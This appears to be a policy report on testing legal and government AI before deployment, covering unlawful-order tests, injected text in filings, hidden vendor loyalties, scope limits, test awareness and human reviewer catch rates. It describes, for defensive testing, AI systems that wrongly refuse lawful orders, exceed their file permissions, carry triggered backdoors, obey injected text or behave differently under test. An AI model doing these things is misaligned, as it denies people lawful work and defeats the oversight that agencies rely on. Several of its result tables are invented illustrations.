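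A panel might settle an important question for the future, but it is too slow for an official who needs an answer the same day. For everyday disagreements, the system could name the law the order appears to break and then stop. The official could then get a written opinion from a lawyer outside their chain of command, or carry out the order personally and sign for it. The second option gives anyone injured by the order a human official they can at least try to sue, but it works only if enough human officials remain to do the work.

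This arrangement is tolerable only if the system seldom refuses lawful orders. The authors say perhaps the most significant objection to their proposal is that it could slow the government's adoption of AI. They are optimistic about solving this problem but say the work remains to be done. Excessive caution can also be dangerous. The workshop discussed an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and leaves soldiers on its own side exposed.

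### Testing with matched pairs

A test has to count both *wrongful compliance* (carrying out an unlawful instruction) and *wrongful refusal* (rejecting a lawful one), because a system can get a perfect score on the first by refusing every instruction, or on the second by following every instruction.

A matched-pair test uses pairs of instructions that differ only in the fact that makes one of them unlawful. For example, an official tells the system to stop a claimant's payments. In one version, the claimant's time to respond to a notice has run out, and in the other, the claimant has ten days left. The tone, length and subject are the same, so the system cannot pass by reacting to alarming words. Independent lawyers label the instructions beforehand. If they disagree about a pair, it goes into a separate set, where the right response is to stop and ask.

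The table shows invented results for 500 pairs, or 1,000 instructions.

| What the system does | Pairs | Wrongful compliance | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the unlawful instruction and carries out the lawful one | 430 | 0 | 0 |
| Carries out both | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Refuses both | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Carries out the unlawful instruction and refuses the lawful one | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 500 | 25 (5%) | 50 (10%) |

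The system handles 92.5% of the test instructions correctly, but half of those instructions are unlawful, and in a real agency the share should be tiny. Suppose officials give the system 100,000 instructions, of which 100 are unlawful. At the same rates, it refuses 95 of the unlawful instructions and carries out 5, but it also refuses 9,990 of the 99,900 lawful ones. Fewer than 1 in 100 of its refusals are correct. Officials would soon learn to override refusals without reading them, so the 95 correct ones would protect hardly anyone.

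For half of its refusals to be right, a model could wrongly refuse only about 1 in 1,000 lawful instructions, a rate too low to measure reliably with a test of 500. OpenAI's published figures for GPT-4.5, an early 2025 model, show a far higher rate of wrongful refusal. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, the model refused 85% to 99% of the requests it should have refused, but complied with only 71% to 85% of those it should have accepted. Those tests concerned forbidden content rather than unlawful orders, and newer models may do much better, so an agency needs its own figures.

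The distribution of the 25 cases of wrongful compliance also matters. If they are spread evenly over the test, the system has a general weakness. If they all come from 50 pairs about detention, the system carries out half of the unlawful detention orders and should not handle detention.

Some of the tasks should be lawful but quicker to finish by illegal means, because a system can break the law without being told to. Testers should also submit the same requests under men's and women's names. O'Keefe and colleagues warn in their workshop report that a system might learn to refuse men more often because it associates them with violent crime.

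That report also lists general weaknesses of AI benchmarks, two of which matter a lot here. Test questions can leak into a model's training data, and correct answers can go out of date, for example when the law changes. The testers therefore need new, secret pairs for each round. They should score what the agent does with its tools, because an agent could write a principled refusal and stop the payments anyway. The test should also look like ordinary work, in case the system behaves better when it detects a test.

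### Filings that try to steer the system

Courts and agencies have to read documents written by people who want a particular result. *Prompt injection* is text placed in a document so that an AI will treat the text as an instruction. A party could put such text in a filing or in evidence, perhaps where a human reader would not notice it.

The system must treat a party's document as information, never as a command. This is difficult in law because ordinary briefs also tell the judge what to do, and the system can't ignore requests for a ruling that the party is entitled to make. Testers can check whether the result changes when they add text that contains no new fact or argument. They would run each case with and without such text, in every type of file the system accepts, and count how often the result moves towards the party who submitted the document. They should also count how often the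 system warns a human about the added text, and how often it flags an innocent document.

Flattery and pressure call for a similar test. Testers add praise, threats, claims of urgency or repeated complaints and check that the result stays the same. They then add an important new document and check that the result changes, because a system that never changed its result would pass the first step.

A party with access to the same model can gain an advantage without hidden text by writing many versions of a brief, running each one through the model, and filing the version that wins. If each rewording has an independent 5% chance of turning a losing brief into a winning one, 20 attempts give about a 64% chance of finding a winner. Reporting only that an average of 5% of results changed would therefore badly understate the advantage of a party who can keep trying. The test report should include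 the most favourable result from many rewordings of each case, alongside the average.

Forethought considers current methods insufficient for measuring lawfulness, flattery and resistance to manipulation. Resisting a fixed set of known tricks is particularly weak evidence, because real parties will invent new ones. Some testers should therefore be free to try whatever they like, but successful methods should stay confidential until the vendor has fixed the weaknesses they exploit.

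### Secret loyalties

A system could also favour its vendor or a particular official because someone built that preference into it. Its results must not depend on their interests. Testers can replace one company's name in a contract dispute with the vendor's and see whether the result changes. They can also swap the names of an official's political allies and opponents.

Testers should be able to expose a crude bias by swapping names, but they probably won't find one that appears only after a particular phrase or date, because they would have to guess the trigger. The agency therefore needs records of who trained the system, what data they used and who has changed it since. It could also run a random sample of cases through a different vendor's system and investigate any differences in the results. OMB accepts queries and observed outputs from agencies that lack access to the model. These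 may be adequate evidence of accuracy, but they are poor evidence that nobody has hidden a loyalty in the system.

### Staying within scope

A system should use only the files, accounts and powers it has permission to use for the task, even if it can access others that would help. This requirement is separate from obeying the law. For example, a benefits system might open a claimant's medical records to settle a question about income. If the agency lawfully holds both the medical and income records, the system may have broken no law, but it still lacked permission to open the medical records.

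Agencies cannot assume that a system will respect these limits just because someone has told it to. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers' methods for making AI systems do what people intend frequently failed even in the most advanced models, and the workshop report from a year later still calls the problem unsolved. Agencies should therefore give little weight to a vendor's assurance without a test.

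To test for this, the agency can set tasks that would be easier with a file the system has no permission to use, leave the file within reach, and count how often the system opens it. It can also run matching tasks in which the system does have permission, and count how often it needlessly holds back. The agency should also lock whatever it can, because a system without a password for the medical records is less likely to read them, even if it tries.

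### Can anyone measure neutrality?

Any language model that US federal agencies buy must also be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. An executive order of July 2025 set out these two principles, and the OMB memorandum of December 2025 told agencies how to put them into contracts. Truth-seeking roughly means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. Neutrality means developers do not deliberately build partisan judgements into answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

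Vendors show compliance mostly through documents, including an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer built and tested the model, and guidance for users. They also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for bias test results, but the memorandum sets no passing score, just as OMB sets none for high-impact AI.

The concern behind the rule has some basis. In early 2024 Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and it refused to depict a white couple but agreed to depict couples of other races. O'Keefe and colleagues also cite research that consistently found models express political views closest to the centre left. They add that critics further left have often complained of bias too.

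The dispute is about whether a test can establish neutrality. Testers can make mirrored requests, such as for the best case for a tax rise and the best case against it, and compare the quality of the answers. This works reasonably well for matters of opinion, but on a factual question, treating a true claim and a false one equally would violate the truth-seeking principle. Someone then has to decide which questions are factual, and political opponents often disagree about that. Forethought supports both principles and wants them refined and written into statute, but says current methods do not measure them well enough.

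A narrower test avoids much of this dispute for systems that handle individual cases. Testers could submit the same application for a protest permit on behalf of groups with opposing politics. The law generally forbids officials from favouring one group's views over the other's, so the correct difference in approval rates is zero, whatever the testers believe. A model's score on a political questionnaire may not predict whether it passes this test.

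## Designing a test before deployment

Earlier sections listed many things a tester could measure, from missing precedents to instructions hidden in a filing. A court or agency must also decide which cases to use, how many it needs, who determines the right answers and what result is good enough. A well-documented example from New York shows what happens when nobody makes these decisions.

### What New York has in place of error rates

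Williams read the court rules, policies, bar reports and training materials on AI in New York the way a software engineer reads interviews with future users, as a record of what people need. Williams derived fifteen requirements for evaluating legal AI from them.

| Group | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Results to report | Failure rates for each task; effects on the workflow, such as rework; a comparison with current practice; errors typical of AI, such as accepting a false premise; performance against a threshold for the task |
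| Means of testing | Shared test sets with reference answers; software for testing a tool on one's own files; a way to establish correct answers; a record of the conditions of each test |
| Qualities of the evaluation | Separate figures for each task; new tests when the tool, the law or the data changes; a history of tools and data; confidentiality; inputs as messy as real ones; coverage of different languages and jurisdictions |

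Williams bases some of these, such as a way to establish correct answers, on measurement and software practice, not on New York's documents. The demand for error rates does come from the documents. Legal educators tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate, and a playbook for legal aid organisations tells each of them to establish its own. But the state bar association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

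Institutions instead prescribe training, written policies, checklists and human review, which Williams calls substituting process for evidence. A checklist can remind a lawyer to verify a draft, but the lawyer still won't know whether to spend the next hour on quotations or on missing cases, because nobody has measured which of the two the tool gets wrong more often. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi, a law firm's written policy required independent verification, but a lawyer still filed invented material. The court ordered the lawyer to take training courses on AI.

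Small private pilots produce evidence, but the people who run them do not share the results. As a result, legal aid clinics repeat the same work with too few cases, and one New York judge improvised reliability experiments during a dispute.

The argument probably holds for much of the United States, although Williams covers only New York's documents on competence and verification and notes that other states' guidance has different emphases. Documents also can't show what a large firm or a vendor has measured privately. But the American Bar Association's opinion, which creates much of the demand for evidence, applies its national model rules, and OMB similarly asks whether an agency tested its system without providing a field for the score. For countries with different legal systems, the argument is only a hypothesis.

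Testers can estimate an error rate for generated documents by checking a random sample. Lawyers have used software for over a decade to find relevant documents in large collections, and courts accept it because people can check its results this way. Williams goes too far in arguing that such statistics do not apply to generated documents because each one is unique. Disability claims are also unique, and an agency can still draw 1,000 at random and count the wrong results. Williams's own first requirement, a failure rate for each task, depends on this kind of sampling. Checking a generated document often costs much more than checking whether a document is relevant, which is a reason to plan the test carefully.

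### The procedure in order

1. Define the task and its limits, including who will use the tool and which cases it must leave alone.
2. List the possible errors and rank them by severity.
3. Build reference answers by having experts decide the test cases without seeing the tool's output.
4. Fix the thresholds in writing, and deposit them with someone outside the project.
5. Test the tool on held-out cases, meaning cases that nobody used to build or adjust it.
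6. Stage a *shadow run*, in which the tool handles real incoming cases but its output has no effect on them.
7. Run a limited trial, in which some work is done with the tool and a comparison group of cases goes through without it.

The agency should set the thresholds before it sees the results, because people who have spent two years on a project tend to find almost any result acceptable. It should also record every attempt and use fresh cases each time. If a tool exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing by luck on each attempt, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

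The US Social Security Administration, for example, completed about 2.36 million initial disability claims in fiscal year 2025 and took an average of 226 days on each, according to its *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027*. The agency plans to develop AI that helps draft decisions and to add AI summaries to its medical evidence software.

Suppose an agency wants a tool that reads an adult's claim and recommends approval or denial, or flags the claim as contested and recommends nothing. An examiner makes the decision. The tool does not handle children's claims. The tool and all its figures are invented.

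| Error | Severity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on evidence that is not in the claimant's file | Critical | Below 1 in 1,000 claims |
| Recommends denying someone who clearly qualifies | Serious | Below 6% of such people, overall and for scanned files |
| Recommends approving someone who clearly does not qualify | Moderate | Below 8% of such people |
| Fails to flag a contested claim | Moderate | Flags at least 70% of contested claims and at most 20% of clear ones |
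| Misspells a name or gets a harmless date wrong | Minor | Count only |

For the first three rows, the agency has to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit. A measured rate just under 6% would not be enough.

### When lawyers disagree about the answer

Experts often disagree about legal questions, even narrow ones. For *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two people trained in French civil law read 1,015 pairs, each made up of a court passage and a legal article, and judged whether the court had applied the article without citing it. They agreed on 66.6% of the pairs, and a third person settled the other 339.

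Raw agreement flatters the experts, because two people who tossed coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement in the French study was about 50%, so kappa was 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters even more when one answer is common. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people judged whether AI agents had followed a written policy. They agreed 74% of the time, but kappa was only 0.31 because both called most of the agents' work compliant.

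Averaging the experts' scores doesn't resolve their disagreement. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts rated documents for compliance with the EU AI Act. Their scores for one credit-scoring system were 1, 5 and 5, and the average of 3.7 doesn't match any expert's judgment.

A better method starts by having each expert answer without seeing the other experts' answers, the tool's output or the original decision. The experts should also have held different roles in such cases. Three people who learned the rules from the agency's own manual may agree perfectly and all repeat the manual's mistakes, so the disability panel consists of a former examiner, a lawyer for claimants and a retired judge.

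Narrow questions also help reviewers agree. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), agreement between reviewers on correctness was 11% higher when they judged each legal point in an answer separately than when they gave the whole answer a five-point score. But a reviewer who starts from the points in the answer can overlook one that is missing. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) avoids this by starting from the issues an answer should cover. Seven Korean lawyers, in two groups that could not communicate, checked whether a model's answers covered each of 300 issues and reached the right conclusion on it.

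According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), there is "no settled standard" for choosing between such checklists and asking experts which of two answers is better. Checklists have a clear advantage for approval, because a court needs to know whether a memo is good enough, and a comparison only shows whether it is better than another.

Some disagreement will remain after all this, often because the law itself is unclear. The French study links its disputes to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between the clear core of a legal concept and its uncertain edge. A third expert's vote can break a tie at the edge, but the question remains unclear. A tool that agreed with the outvoted expert would then be marked wrong for a defensible answer.

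Settled and contested cases need separate scores. Suppose a panel reads 1,200 disability claims and is unanimous on 900, of which 400 clearly qualify and 500 clearly do not. The tool is either right or wrong on these 900. For each of the other 300, the panel records the range of results it considers defensible, and the tool should flag the claim and set out the arguments on each side. A recommendation outside that range still counts as an error.

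An agency could abuse this by moving every difficult claim into the contested group, where the tool can hardly fail. The panel should therefore sort the claims before anyone runs the tool, and the agency should publish the size of both groups.

### Past decisions as an answer key

The agency's past decisions contain past errors, so checking the tool against them is a poor substitute for the panel, though much cheaper. GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2017) estimated that the approval rate for a typical claim on appeal could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on which judge heard it, after accounting for other factors. Officials replied that such variation was not surprising in complex cases. Even so, a tool can't closely match decisions like these without learning which judge heard each case.

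Errors that all point in one direction are worse, because a tool can learn them. *Disability Insurance* (Low and Pistaferri, 2025) matched survey answers to administrative records and found that work-disabled women were 12.8 percentage points more likely to be rejected than work-disabled men with similar health, jobs and backgrounds. Noise in people's reports of their own limitations makes the overall error rate look too high, but the gap between women and men remained. A tool that copied past decisions perfectly would score 100% when tested against them and would reproduce that gap.

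Past decisions can also come from an unrepresentative group. Amsterdam used the results of earlier investigations to train a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but staff flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary work, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

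Old decisions still provide a human baseline. Once the disability panel has reached its own answers, it can compare them with the original decisions to see how often examiners got clear cases wrong. Here, examiners had denied 28 of the 400 people who clearly qualified, or 7%, so the agency set the tool's limit at 6%.

### How many cases the test needs

If a tool fails at a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

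95% upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

A hundred cases without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. To show that the disability tool relies on evidence from outside the file in fewer than 1 in 1,000 claims, the agency needs about 3,000 test claims without a failure. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000. If the tool handled every initial claim at the Social Security Administration, even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would affect about 236 people a year.

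A test that allows no failures will also reject some good tools. If a tool's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, it still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 claims. Allowing one failure in about 4,750 claims gives the same protection against bad tools and cuts the chance of rejecting this tool to about 8%. The agency has to choose between the two designs before testing, and can't switch from 3,000 claims to 4,750 after seeing a failure.

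The upper bound assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose a research tool produces 3,000 correct citations in 150 memos. If its errors tend to affect a whole memo at a time, the test is closer to 150 independent cases than to 3,000, and the upper bound is closer to 2% than to 0.1%.

Comparing two error rates takes more cases still. To tell rates *p₁* and *p₂* apart, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the *power* of the test), each group needs about

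n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For 4% and 5%, this gives 7.84 × 0.0859 ÷ 0.0001, or about 6,700 cases in each group. For 4% and 6%, it gives about 1,860. A trial with 200 cases is therefore too small to show that an agency's tool is "slightly more accurate than staff".

A test needs fewer cases if the tool and the examiners are given the same ones, because only the cases where one is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. If both are wrong on 3% of cases, only the tool on another 1% and only the examiners on another 2%, about 2,350 shared cases are enough to distinguish the tool's 4% error rate from the examiners' 5%.

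The required sample size is hardest to reach for small groups. If 2% of claimants have medical records in another language, a random sample of 4,750 claims includes about 95 of them. Finding no failures among those 95 would show only that the group's failure rate is below about 3%, thirty times the limit. The agency can draw extra claims from that group, but if it receives only 400 a year, it would take more than seven years to collect the 3,000 it needs. In that case, it should say openly that it cannot show the limit is met for these claimants, and keep examiners working from the full file.

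Testers can find rare errors faster by choosing difficult files, such as one that contains a relative's records. This helps show how a tool fails, but it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary work, so testers need to score these files separately.

A large agency can staff this test. If it takes 20 minutes to check one claim for outside evidence, 4,750 claims take about 1,600 hours. If three experts each review 1,200 claims at 90 minutes per claim, that adds 5,400 hours. The total is about a year's work for four people. A county with 2,000 claims a year could not justify this and would have to share a test with others.

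### An average that hid a failure

The tool makes one critical error in 4,750 claims, attributing another patient's blood test to the claimant. It recommends approving 25 of the 500 people who clearly do not qualify, which gives an upper bound of about 7% on that error rate. It flags 225 of the 300 contested claims and 108 of the 900 clear ones. All of these results are within the limits.

It also recommends denying 14 of the 400 people who clearly qualify. That is 3.5%, with an upper bound of about 5.4%, compared with 7% for the examiners. But the agency had set a separate limit for scanned files.

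| People who clearly qualify | Number | Tool would deny | Examiners denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed files | 320 | 4 (1.3%) | 20 (6.3%) |
| Scanned files | 80 | 10 (12.5%) | 8 (10%) |
| All | 400 | 14 (3.5%) | 28 (7%) |

The tool fails on scanned files, at double the limit. Anyone who saw only the bottom row would have approved it for everybody. The agency can still use it for typed files. The one critical error was in a scanned file, so the 3,800 typed claims contained none, which puts the upper bound on their critical error rate at about 0.8 in 1,000. Restricting the tool to typed files is legitimate because the agency named the group and its limit in advance. If it had checked fifty groups afterwards and dropped the bad ones, the remaining figures would overstate the tool's performance.

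### The shadow run

Next the agency runs the tool on typed claims as they arrive, while examiners decide them as usual without seeing the output. The experts then review the claims on which the tool and the examiners disagree, along with a random sample of those on which they agree, because both can be wrong. Suppose the tool and the examiners agree on 17,600 of 20,000 claims, and both are wrong in 2% of those. Reviewing only the 2,400 disagreements would miss 352 errors.

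Amsterdam's welfare model shows both the value of a shadow run and the danger of moving on too soon. The city first ran the model, Smart Check, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. The city removed most of this gap by adjusting the weight of different cases in the training data. It then used the new version on all incoming applications in the summer of 2023.

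In the live pilot the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports found that Dutch nationals were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. Investigations mostly increased, although the city had wanted fewer, and they were barely more likely to find a problem than before. The model had completely replaced the old screening, so the city had no comparison group and could not tell how staff would have handled the same applications. The city shelved the project that November.

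A second shadow run, on new applications, would probably have exposed the reversal before it affected anyone. The city deserves credit for stopping and for giving journalists the means to discover the problem. But its public register entry, the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, still describes the model as fairer than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing cases. The entry seems to predate the pilot results, and its status is now "Out of use".

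### The limited trial

In 2024, the UK Home Office used a comparison group to test a tool that summarises asylum interviews. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers 334 cases handled with the tool and 95 without it. Officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. Reviewers found similar quality in a sample of decisions from both groups, and the department concluded that the tool had not affected quality.

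The trial had too few cases to support that conclusion. Even with every case reviewed, if 10% of ordinary decisions were defective, the trial could not have reliably detected a rise to less than a little over 20% (own arithmetic). The department does say it had too few cases to test fully for differences between groups.

A more serious problem is that specialists read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. This was the right way to protect applicants, but it means the trial measured the tool and the specialists' check together. A full rollout without that check could go considerably worse. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a critique from a digital rights campaign group, points out that outsiders do not know how the 9% were distributed by nationality, language or complexity. If most of them came from one language, the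 average would again have hidden how often the tool failed for that language.

For the disability tool, the agency decides that the test must be able to detect a rise in clearly wrong decisions from 4% to 6%, which takes about 1,900 claims in each group. It assigns typed claims at random and gives every examiner some with the tool and some without. Otherwise the tool could look harsh just because strict examiners used it more. Experts who don't know which claims used the tool then review the decisions.

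They find 76 clearly wrong decisions without the tool (4%) and 57 with it (3%). Allowing for chance, the tool's true effect on the error rate could be anything from a drop of 2.2 percentage points to a rise of 0.2 points. The agency can rule out a substantial increase in errors but can't claim that the tool improves decisions.

Based on these results, examiners may use the tool for adults' claims with typed files, but they handle scanned files without it. If the vendor fixes how the tool handles scans, the new version goes through the held-out test again. The trial gives little information about whether examiners checked the recommendations or just accepted good ones. Finding that out requires a separate test with planted errors.

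### Why a passed test may not carry over

Published judgments are widely available online, so test cases may be in a model's training data, and a model that appears to predict the outcome of a well-known appeal may have memorized it. Testers should use confidential files or cases decided after the model's training ended, and compare the results with those on older published cases. If the model gets 95% of the old cases right and 80% of the new ones, only the 80% is a useful guide to its accuracy on future cases. Testers also have to remove anything in the files that reveals the outcome, such as a later letter about payments in a disability file.

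Test files are often cleaner than real ones. Williams warns that results on clean text do not transfer to a 500-page scanned record. Official labels can hide the difference. The Social Security Administration acquired 60% of its medical evidence electronically in 2025 and aims for 93% in 2026, but from 2026 it counts faxed evidence as electronic. A faxed page is an image of text and is sometimes hard to read. A vendor that tested on "electronic records" may never have tried its tool on faxes, so testers should sample files exactly as they arrive, including any crooked pages.

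Some models can tell a test from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used the internal activity of six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 for every model on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the scores may reflect differences in style between the two kinds of prompt, and a model that registers a difference does not necessarily act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much the same anyway. But it also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, and a case where an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

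Because the shadow run uses real claims, it can also show, with little extra work, whether a benefits tool does better on test claims, though there is little reason to think it would do so deliberately. If the error rate is 2% in the held-out test and 5% in the shadow run on similar files, something is wrong. The tool may have recognized the test, the test cases may have leaked, or their text may have been cleaner than that of real claims.

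Finally, the vendor may change the model after the test. Williams notes that performance is often unstable even within a single named version, so the version name in the contract is little evidence that the tool still behaves as it did when tested. The agency can keep 500 test claims, run them every week and count how many recommendations change. Language models vary somewhat from run to run, so the agency should first run the set several times without any update to measure the normal variation. If 5 recommendations usually change and one week 40 do, the agency can tell that the tool has probably changed since the test, even before checking whether the new answers are better.

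## Testing whether human reviewers catch the errors

Most rules on legal and government AI rely on a person to check the output before it takes effect. An agency that relies on this review as a safeguard has to test the review too.

### Why test the person and the system together

A more accurate system can lead to more wrong decisions if its errors are harder to spot. Suppose system A gets 4% of cases wrong but links each finding to a page in the file, and reviewers catch 80% of its errors. System B gets only 2% wrong but gives fluent explanations without sources, and reviewers catch 40% of its errors. After review, 0.8% of A's cases and 1.2% of B's are still wrong, so a buyer who tested the systems without reviewers would choose the one that leaves more errors.

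According to Williams, describing how well people rely on a system requires two rates: how often they accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output (the catch rate). A reviewer who approves everything scores 100% on the first and zero on the second. If the system is right 98% of the time, that reviewer is also right 98% of the time, so overall accuracy doesn't show that the reviewer catches no errors. The share of all outputs that reviewers accept doesn't show this either, because a high share could mean a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer.

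### Judges with risk scores

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the bail hearings at which the judge would see the output of a risk assessment tool. The tool scores an arrested person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime and recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). When judges didn't see the recommendation, they made the same choice as the tool about 70% of the time. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points.

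The tool did not change the judges' error rate. An error could mean demanding cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe what that person would have done, but because the hearings were assigned at random, the researchers could still estimate the difference in error rates between hearings with and without the tool. They also found that following the tool every time would have produced more errors than the judges made, mostly by demanding cash bail unnecessarily, so the judges were right to keep disagreeing with it.

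Other research is mixed on whether people know when to disagree with an algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they picked out relevant facts that it lacked. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites experiments in which people discounted accurate advice and relied on inaccurate advice. It also cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. Frequent overrides therefore don't show that reviewers are catching errors.

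A risk score is also harder to check than most output from a language model, because a judge can compare a summary with the source document but has no way to look up whether a defendant will miss a hearing.

### Lawyers and judges with language models

The best evidence that AI can improve human review comes from debt collection. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a US court can enter a default judgment for the creditor. In Los Angeles, court attorneys first check the papers against more than a dozen requirements. They spend about four minutes on each case, although the files average 55 pages. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited a random sample of 92 requests. The court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.

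The researchers built an assistant that recommends whether each requirement is met and quotes the relevant passages. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate in judging the requirements and took 25.9% less time. They also found 17 of 18 cases in which the creditor had asked for too much, compared with 11 for students without it (this report's calculation from the published rates).

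Those defects are in the creditor's papers, not in the assistant's work. The students also caught most of the assistant's errors, but they sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted students got right. The gains from good advice outweighed these losses. The study may not predict results in the court, since the students had more time than court staff but far less experience.

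Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) ran a much larger trial in Pakistan, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow*. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to three groups. One got an AI assistant with training on how to use it, another got the assistant with only general technology training, and the third got only the general training. In a district with a median share of judges in the first group, courts resolved an estimated 6.3% more cases. Appeals fell slightly. The trial is good evidence that the assistant sped up the courts, but the fall in appeals is weak evidence that judges caught its errors, because many wrong decisions are never appealed.

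Two trials with law students measured the quality of finished work. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. A later trial gave 127 students six assignments to complete with OpenAI's o1-preview, a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or no AI. Both tools substantially improved quality on four of the six, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025). *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports that Vincent AI did not introduce more hallucinations. The grades in both trials combine the tool's accuracy with the student's checking, so they don't measure how often students caught the tool's errors.

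Catch rates probably also depend on who the reviewers are. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment outside law in which members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of cases and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. An agency should therefore test the staff who will do the reviewing.

### A seeded-error test

An agency can measure the catch rate directly by planting known errors in files and counting how many its reviewers find. No court or agency appears to have published a catch rate measured this way, so the figures below are invented.

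The testers start with files for which an expert panel has established the correct answers. They plant errors of the kinds the tool made in earlier tests, including omissions, such as a summary that leaves out an arrest mentioned on page 140. Reviewers know the agency runs such tests, but not which files are part of one. If the files are mixed in with live work, someone has to remove the planted errors before any decision goes out. A court should use motions it has already decided, since it can't risk a false precedent influencing a real ruling.

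Suppose the testers plant 200 errors, one per file, among 4,000 files.

| | Reviewers accept | Reviewers reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 3,724 | 76 | 3,800 |
| Planted error | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The catch rate is 120 out of 200, or 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 53% to 67%. The interval would be wider if some reviewers were much better than others. The test gives only a rough estimate of any one person's catch rate. If ten people each saw 20 of the errors, someone who found 12 could have a true catch rate from about 39% to 78%.

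The reviewers also rejected 76 of the correct outputs, or 2%. At that rate, in the earlier illustration of 100,000 decisions, reviewers would overturn 1,960 of the 98,000 correct decisions while catching 1,200 errors. With the 800 errors they miss, 2,760 people would end up with a wrong decision, compared with 2,000 without any review. A second official could recheck the 3,160 rejected outputs, which is far less work than reviewing all 100,000 twice.

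In this test, 5% of files contain planted errors, but the tool errs in only 2% of cases. Reviewers may look harder when they meet errors more often than usual, which would make the catch rate higher than in normal use. Including the same 200 errors at the real rate would take 10,000 files, so a smaller agency may have to accept the 5% error rate and treat the result as optimistic.

### What happens when the workload rises

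The catch rate applies only to the workload at which the agency measured it. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors at 40 files a day and 30% at 80 files a day. If the system makes 2,000 errors in 100,000 decisions, doubling the workload raises the number of uncaught errors from 800 to 1,400. A test of the system alone would not detect this change, because the system's accuracy stays the same. To get back to 800 uncaught errors at the higher workload, the vendor would have to cut the system's error rate from 2% to about 1.1%.

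Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors after deployment than in a pilot. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites research suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely too much on automated advice. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) proposes a model in which judges respond differently to an algorithm when their capacity is limited and when they see its advice in more of their cases. Although this effect is modelled rather than measured, it gives agencies a reason to distrust results from a small pilot in which reviewers saw the tool's output only occasionally.

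The seeded test should therefore run at the agency's planned workload, and at a higher one in case staff leave or claims surge. About 40 planted errors at each workload are enough to detect a fall from 60% to 30% in the share that reviewers catch. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes about 380 at each.

### Five requirements for human review

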